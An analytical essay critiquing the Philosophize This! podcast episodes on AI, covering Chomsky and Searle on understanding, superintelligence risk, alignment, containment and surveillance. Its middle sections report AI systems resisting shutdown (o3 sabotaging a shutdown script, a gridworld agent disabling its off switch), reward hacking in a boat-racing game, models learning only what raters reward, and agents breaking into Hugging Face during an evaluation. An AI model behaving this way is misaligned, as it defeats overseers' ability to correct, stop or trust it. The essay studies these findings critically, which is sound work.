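Chomsky could answer that a proof isn't yet an explanation. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but when she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the construction achieved,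 it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

Mathematics is also a favorable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a theory in physics has to be tested against measurements. AlphaFold, the best-known AI success in an empirical science, isn't a chatbot, but it fits Chomsky's distinction rather well. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence without supplying a theory of how the protein folds. Its predictions were useful enough to earn two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The article calls successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", which seems much too harsh.

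West was more careful here than the article he drew on. He said that language models couldn't do these things "in their current form", and the models of 2026 have had much more training. The article said that a breakthrough in understanding "cannot" come while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. The proofs are strong evidence against that forecast if finding new ideas is enough for understanding, but Searle's argument implies that it isn't.

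### Asking ChatGPT about itself

West reads out a quotation saying that language models don't "make novel scientific discoveries" and don't understand content as humans do, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote it, not Chomsky. He says he had asked ChatGPT to defend itself and "it told me Chomsky's right."

It's a good joke but a bad argument. If ChatGPT doesn't understand what it says, its agreement is no more evidence than a parrot's would be. If it does understand, its claim about itself is false. Either way, a listener has to judge the claim on the evidence, regardless of who made it.

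West also doesn't say how he worded the question or whether he asked more than once. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give answers that human raters preferred, and in Watumull's conversation it was already denying that it had views of its own. Its modest answer to West may reflect that training. The quotation's claim about scientific discoveries was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023 but is no longer true of language models.

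### "This is ME talking"

After presenting Chomsky's case, West says that even if language models are nowhere near AGI, AI is already very dangerous because people believe AGI is close. He blames this belief on a "three headed monster". Technology companies exaggerate to attract funding, and the media repeat their claims for clicks. Some futurists expect a "technojesus savior" to solve every problem. Many people want to live in the age of the AI revolution, as if they were in a film.

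West worries that people who believe ChatGPT is intelligent may take it for an all-knowing oracle and forget that a few people at a company, with their own agendas, chose its training data. They may ask it how to live, or even let it make political decisions, and accept on faith any decisions that make no sense to them.

The three heads explain why people might believe in AGI whether or not it was coming, but they don't show that it wasn't. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. By September 2026, he writes, "the wild prophecies have come true", so some of what sounded like hype in 2023 was a fair forecast.

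The warning about trust holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Web Summit's *'Playing with fancy toys'* describes a controlled test by the French company Nabla in which a chatbot, asked "Should I kill myself?", replied "I think you should". Someone could follow that advice without holding an opinion about AGI. A more capable system might deserve more trust on some questions, but it would still reflect its makers' choices.

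West then returns to Chomsky for a last argument, that worrying about the singularity, the point at which AI outruns human control, takes time away from dealing with nuclear war and climate change. West asks on Chomsky's behalf how long we will go on "playing around with fancy toys", a phrase that echoes the title of the Web Summit article. West partly adopts the argument, saying he is trying to help by spreading these ideas.

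He offers no evidence that people who worry about AI worry less about the climate, and some people worry about both. The argument also depends on his earlier one that AI is a toy. If it is, fearing it is a waste of time, but if AI could be dangerous, it belongs on the list with climate change and nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear weapons doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether West contradicts himself

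West opens episode 184 with a much more favorable view of ChatGPT. He proposes defining intelligence broadly, as the ability to understand, learn, solve problems, adapt to new situations and produce results that achieve one's objectives. By that definition, he says, ChatGPT "is already intelligent", and what remains is "just a matter of degree".

This needn't contradict episode 183, which asked whether machines like ChatGPT are intelligent *in the same way* as humans. In episode 184, West still says they aren't, but adds that human intelligence is only one kind, and that animals and perhaps machines have others. He had already raised that possibility in 183, right after Chomsky's argument. He does now disagree with Chomsky, who was describing what *any* intelligence needs.

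The definition causes more trouble, because its first requirement is understanding. West had just spent an episode on two thinkers who deny that ChatGPT understands anything, so he can't count it as intelligent by this definition without answering them. He mentions the systems reply to Searle, but only as something that might be true. He could have dropped "understand" from the list, or said he meant only the ability to use information successfully. Either change would make his verdict on ChatGPT reasonable and leave Searle's question open.

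The two episodes are harder to reconcile on how close AGI is. In 183, West says in his own voice that companies are generating "false hype". In 184, he asks whether general intelligence could emerge from many narrow programs working together, and says both sides have to answer "that we just don't KNOW". If nobody knows, West can fairly criticize the companies for being too confident, but he has no basis for saying their forecast is false.

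## Existential risk, jobs and surveillance in the later episodes

West gives most of episode 184 of Philosophize This! to people who think it is a mistake to wait and see, even if nobody knows how close AGI is, because an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. He relies most on the American writer Sam Harris. West told Tannenbaum that Harris's *The Moral Landscape* was one of the first books that made him pause and think about what he was reading, though philosophy went on to "subvert every assumption in those books".

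### Harris's premises

According to West, Harris asks people to accept only two assumptions. The first is substrate independence, the idea that intelligence can run on material other than a brain, such as silicon. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, at whatever speed. If both are true, machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence and go far beyond it.

Harris's third assumption in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, is that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Without this assumption, machine intelligence might stop improving at about our level. Harris bases his case for it partly on speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than the brain's chemistry, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. West leaves out the assumption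 and says superintelligence follows "by necessity".

Continued progress doesn't guarantee that machines will reach human-level intelligence, either. Suppose humans score 100 on some scale of intelligence and a machine scores 50. If the machine gains 20 points in the first year and half as many each year after that, it will keep improving forever but never get past 90.

West then asks listeners to imagine meeting a superintelligence. It might see us as we see honeybees, which can't care about racism in schools because nothing in a hive prepares them to understand it. The more useful comparison, which Harris adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is with people building a house, who kill thousands of insects without hating any of them. Showing that an AI would have no malice therefore doesn't show that it would be safe, because indifference would be enough to make it dangerous.

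### Survival as a means to an end

West's skeptic compares all this to live-action role-playing, in which people in wizard costumes throw pretend missiles at each other in the woods. Anyone who joins in has to accept a long list of premises. The skeptic first questions whether a machine would have a survival instinct, as humans do. In the skeptic's view, a machine just carries out its goal and won't fear being switched off unless somebody programs it to.

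The worried character answers with instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. West quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky says that whether you want to bake a cheesecake or fly to Australia, it helps to have matter and energy and to avoid "dying in the next five minutes".

A small calculation shows why this might be true of machines. Suppose a machine has ten possible futures, one in which it is off and nine that require it to keep running. If its goal is a random ranking of these futures, being off comes first one time in ten. Otherwise the machine has a reason to avoid being turned off, though nobody gave it a wish to live. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results of this kind. But developers don't choose goals at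 random, and they can try to train a system that accepts being turned off.

The worried character also says that "we've run the experiments". By August 2023 researchers had run some, but these fell well short of confirming the idea. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) put learning programs in mazes of a few dozen squares. One program learned to press a button that disabled its own off switch, but such a simple setting is a long way from AGI. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) found that larger language models more often gave answers expressing a wish to avoid shutdown, but these were answers to a questionnaire, not actions.

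Later evidence is better but mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried a similar setup and found that the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly in the instructions that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models resisted in order to complete the task, not to avoid shutdown for its own sake, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. It also suggests that the skeptic is right that a clear instruction is enough in simple cases.

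### Paperclips, cancer and a burning boat

The skeptic then objects that people imagine AI as hostile and obsessed with rank because chimpanzees and humans are, and argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring greater hostility. A deer is far more intelligent than a spider, for example, but campers don't worry that a deer will attack them. The worried character concedes that a superintelligence might be kind, but calls that a "strange thing to be confident about". The comparison with building a house would have been a stronger reply, since a deer is harmless partly because it can't build anything.

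This leads West to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals fit human values and keep fitting them as those values change. His main example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. To play it safe, people give a superintelligence the seemingly harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It improves its methods, mines the earth and eventually uses human bodies as raw material.

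West then offers what he calls a "real world example", in which someone orders a superintelligence to eliminate cancer without killing anybody. It keeps people's heads alive in jars, because most cancers occur in the body. This example is as hypothetical as the paperclip one, though a real case was available. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, even as the boat crashed and caught fire. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

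A system can know what people want without having that as its goal. A skeptic therefore can't dismiss the paperclip story just because a superintelligence would know, as ChatGPT already does, that nobody wants to become a paperclip. West comes closest to this problem when he reports Yudkowsky's view that developers know how to train outward behavior but not inner goals. A model that shared its raters' values and a model that had only learned what they reward could give the same answers throughout training. The difference might show only when the second model had a chance to achieve its goal by other means. Today's language models interpret requests sensibly, which makes the paperclip story less convincing but doesn't remove this worry.

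### The off switch and the prison

The skeptic next suggests giving up on perfect alignment and keeping control instead. The skeptic argues that the machine will need electricity, so people can unplug it, or fire missiles at it if they must. West replies, with a comparison he credits to Russell, that relying on the off switch is like playing chess against a far better computer and planning to checkmate it as soon as it gets too far ahead.

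The comparison assumes the machine is already stronger than its opponents and is playing against them. It works for a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but not for the many weaker systems that people will build first and can turn off.

West recommends Russell's work and says that researchers are moving away from trying to write rules for every unintended consequence, but he doesn't describe what Russell proposes instead. Russell wants machines to be unsure what people value. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell show why this could help. Take a machine that thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being good for people, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −10:

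| The machine's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision adds information the machine lacks. The last row assumes that the person is always right. If the person misjudges a plan with probability *e*, the average falls to 6 − 10*e*, so the machine does better by ignoring the person's decision when the person is wrong more than 40% of the time.

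West's last comparison concerns the containment problem, which is how to keep a highly capable system confined. A prisoner is held by guards who are all five years old and about to burn the prison down. The prisoner could stay behind bars and teach them to read, or talk one of them into opening the door and then help everybody from outside. Even a well-meaning prisoner might choose to get out. West also credits this comparison to Russell, but the best-known version is in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which the show's website recommends with the episode.

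West also says that many companies keep their AI locked up "inside of a black box". Engineers usually use "black box" for a system whose workings nobody can see, not for a secure one. As a description of the industry it was already doubtful in August 2023. Anyone could use ChatGPT, and two weeks earlier Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models for people to download. West is on firmer ground when he says that software has bugs and that a box has to work every time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

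### What the skeptic still doubts

After the dialogue, West returns to Harris's premises and presents critics' objections to them. The critics say that Harris smuggles in the computational theory of mind, on which thinking is a kind of information processing. "Smuggles" is unfair, since Harris states openly in his TED talk that he takes intelligence to be information processing in physical systems. His argument also doesn't require a theory of the whole mind, because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. The critics also cite embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. Programs without bodies produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, though lacking a body might limit what a chatbot can learn about a physical skill such as carpentry.

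The critics' next doubt is about diminishing returns. West says recent progress may have been "low hanging fruit", with a wall coming "very soon". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tests this kind of forecast by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. Progress did not hit a wall soon, at least in software. It could still hit one later, and West's definition of general intelligence requires dealing with the open world, which is messier than a set of programming tasks.

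West's critics also suggest that suitable hardware could take centuries to develop, prove impossible or cost too much to use widely. The doubt about cost is more reasonable than the claim that it's impossible, which seems too strong for anyone who accepts substrate independence, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

The skeptic's last complaint is that by this logic people should worry about everything, including genetic engineering and facial recognition. West guesses that Harris would say they should, and adds that Harris warned about a possible pandemic in a 2015 interview. But plenty of epidemiologists had warned of one too, and being right about a pandemic wouldn't make Harris right about AI. Worrying about everything also doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide what to do first. To decide that, it needs some estimate of how likely each disaster is, which West's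 worried character never gives.

### Scrutiny before release

West opens episode 184 by asking whether technology is only a tool, good or bad depending on who uses it. Near the end he answers that technology isn't neutral. Each new technology has what scholars call affordances, meaning it makes some actions easier and takes others away. Governments usually let a company release a product, watch what happens and regulate afterward. West says that was fine for vacuum pumps in the 1600s, but not for AGI or bioengineering. He wants people to examine such technologies before release, and compares this to the work of the US Food and Drug Administration.

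The case for acting early doesn't really depend on whether technology is neutral, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. A blender may have affordances too, but its maker can recall it. The comparison with the FDA is also imperfect, because a drug company can run a trial to show that its drug is safe, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it. West leaves open whether a government should do the checking and how to avoid stifling innovation.

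West argues that AGI can't be banned the way many countries ban human cloning. "We can't stop at this point," he says. His reasons are that anybody who builds it could make quadrillions of dollars, that GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and that AGI doesn't need a team of scientists the way cloning or a reactor might. The figure probably comes from Russell, who put the value of AGI at about $13.5 quadrillion. But Russell was estimating what the world would gain if everyone lived as well as people in rich countries, and no inventor could collect that.

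The claim about GPUs is weaker still. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates that the computing equipment in Colossus 2, the largest data center operating, has a capacity of 946 megawatts. That is enough to run about two million powerful gaming cards at roughly 450 watts each, far more than anyone could keep in a garage. Better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed, and people can already run published models on far smaller machines, but the companies building the most advanced models depend on huge buildings that inspectors could find.

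West's pessimism about a ban also undercuts his proposal for an FDA for AI. If anyone with a few chips could build AGI in secret, no agency could check it before release. Both a ban and an agency would be more practical if building AGI took a giant data center. The harder obstacle, which West mentions in passing, is that companies and countries are racing and none wants to stop alone.

### Work, media, medicine and school

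Episode 185 moves from hypothetical machines to existing ones. According to the summary on the Philosophize This! website, it begins with a peasant farmer reading a science-fiction novel that happens to describe the coming Industrial Revolution. The episode suggests that generative AI, which produces text and images, could be even more disruptive. The story is persuasive partly because listeners know that the novel came true, but the farmer could not have distinguished it from the novels that didn't.

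The episode contrasts generative AI, which can write something new for each reader, with the older social media algorithms that rank what people have already made. In episode 184, West had already used social media as an example of a small-scale alignment problem. A company that sets its algorithm to maximize engagement will show people misinformation and political anger if those engage them most. With generative AI, the supply of such material is no longer limited by how fast people can write it, which is why the critics in the later episode fear manipulation and unstable democracies.

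The summary names Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as the thinkers behind these warnings. They had published a joint article in The New York Times in March 2023, so their warnings are not independent of one another. Optimists expect AI to expand access to expertise in medicine and education and to raise the level of work an ordinary person can do.

Early studies partly support both sides. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. Novices gained 34% and the most experienced hardly anything, which fits the optimists' prediction. The study doesn't show what happens to jobs, because an employer whose staff solve more problems may hire fewer people. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024)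 tested GPT-4 as an aid for high school students practicing math. The students did much better while they had it, but those with the ordinary chatbot version scored 17% worse than their classmates on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

### Surveillance and the price of safety

Episode 186, *Are we heading for a digital prison?*, applies Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon to algorithms. In this 18th-century prison design, guards can watch any prisoner without the prisoner knowing when, so prisoners behave as if someone were always watching. The episode explains the French philosopher Michel Foucault's 1975 argument that society works in a similar way, because people police themselves to fit the norms of those in power. It also draws on the philosopher Stephen Cave, who divides free will into three abilities: thinking of options,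 choosing among them and carrying the choice through. He proposes a "Freedom Quotient" to measure them. An algorithm could weaken all three, for example by hiding options or by distracting people from what they had decided to do.

The website's summary warns of a digital panopticon that people "may not realize" they live inside. The comparison fails because Bentham's prison works only if the prisoners know about the guards. In episode 187 of Philosophize This!, West presents an account that fits better, by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote in 1990 that control was becoming continuous and hard to notice. A shop's website treats you as what Deleuze calls a "dividual", a bundle of measurable habits, and adjusts what it shows you whether or not you feel watched.

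Most of episode 187 concerns how much freedom to give up for security. West starts with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who argues for total surveillance on the grounds that it would make most crimes pointless, end police brutality and abolish passwords. West counters with a choice between two schools. One records every student all day and has no cheating or bullying, while the other relies on an honor system and has some of both. Many people would prefer the second, and West uses the debate over privacy to explain why. Privacy lets people try out unpopular ideas, and it lets someone who was abused as a child keep the abuser out of their adult life.

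Some of the history in the episode is shaky. To illustrate Giorgio Agamben's view that emergency measures outlast the emergency, West says barbed wire became common only with the First World War, but American ranchers had been using it since the 1870s. The episode's defender of freedom says people almost never get rights back from a government without a bloody revolution, but Britain made everyone carry an identity card in 1939 and dropped the requirement in 1952 without a revolution. West doesn't choose a side, though he says it would be silly either to ban surveillance or to accept Orwell's *1984*. He asks listeners to treat each "accept all cookies" button as a small vote.

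### West on AI since 2023

In his later interview with Tannenbaum, West mentions AI, consciousness and free will among the contemporary subjects the show had turned to. He doesn't say there whether his view of AI has changed, but he does say that philosophers should "continue testing our definitions" as the world changes. By that standard, he should already have tested his own 2023 definition of narrow AI.
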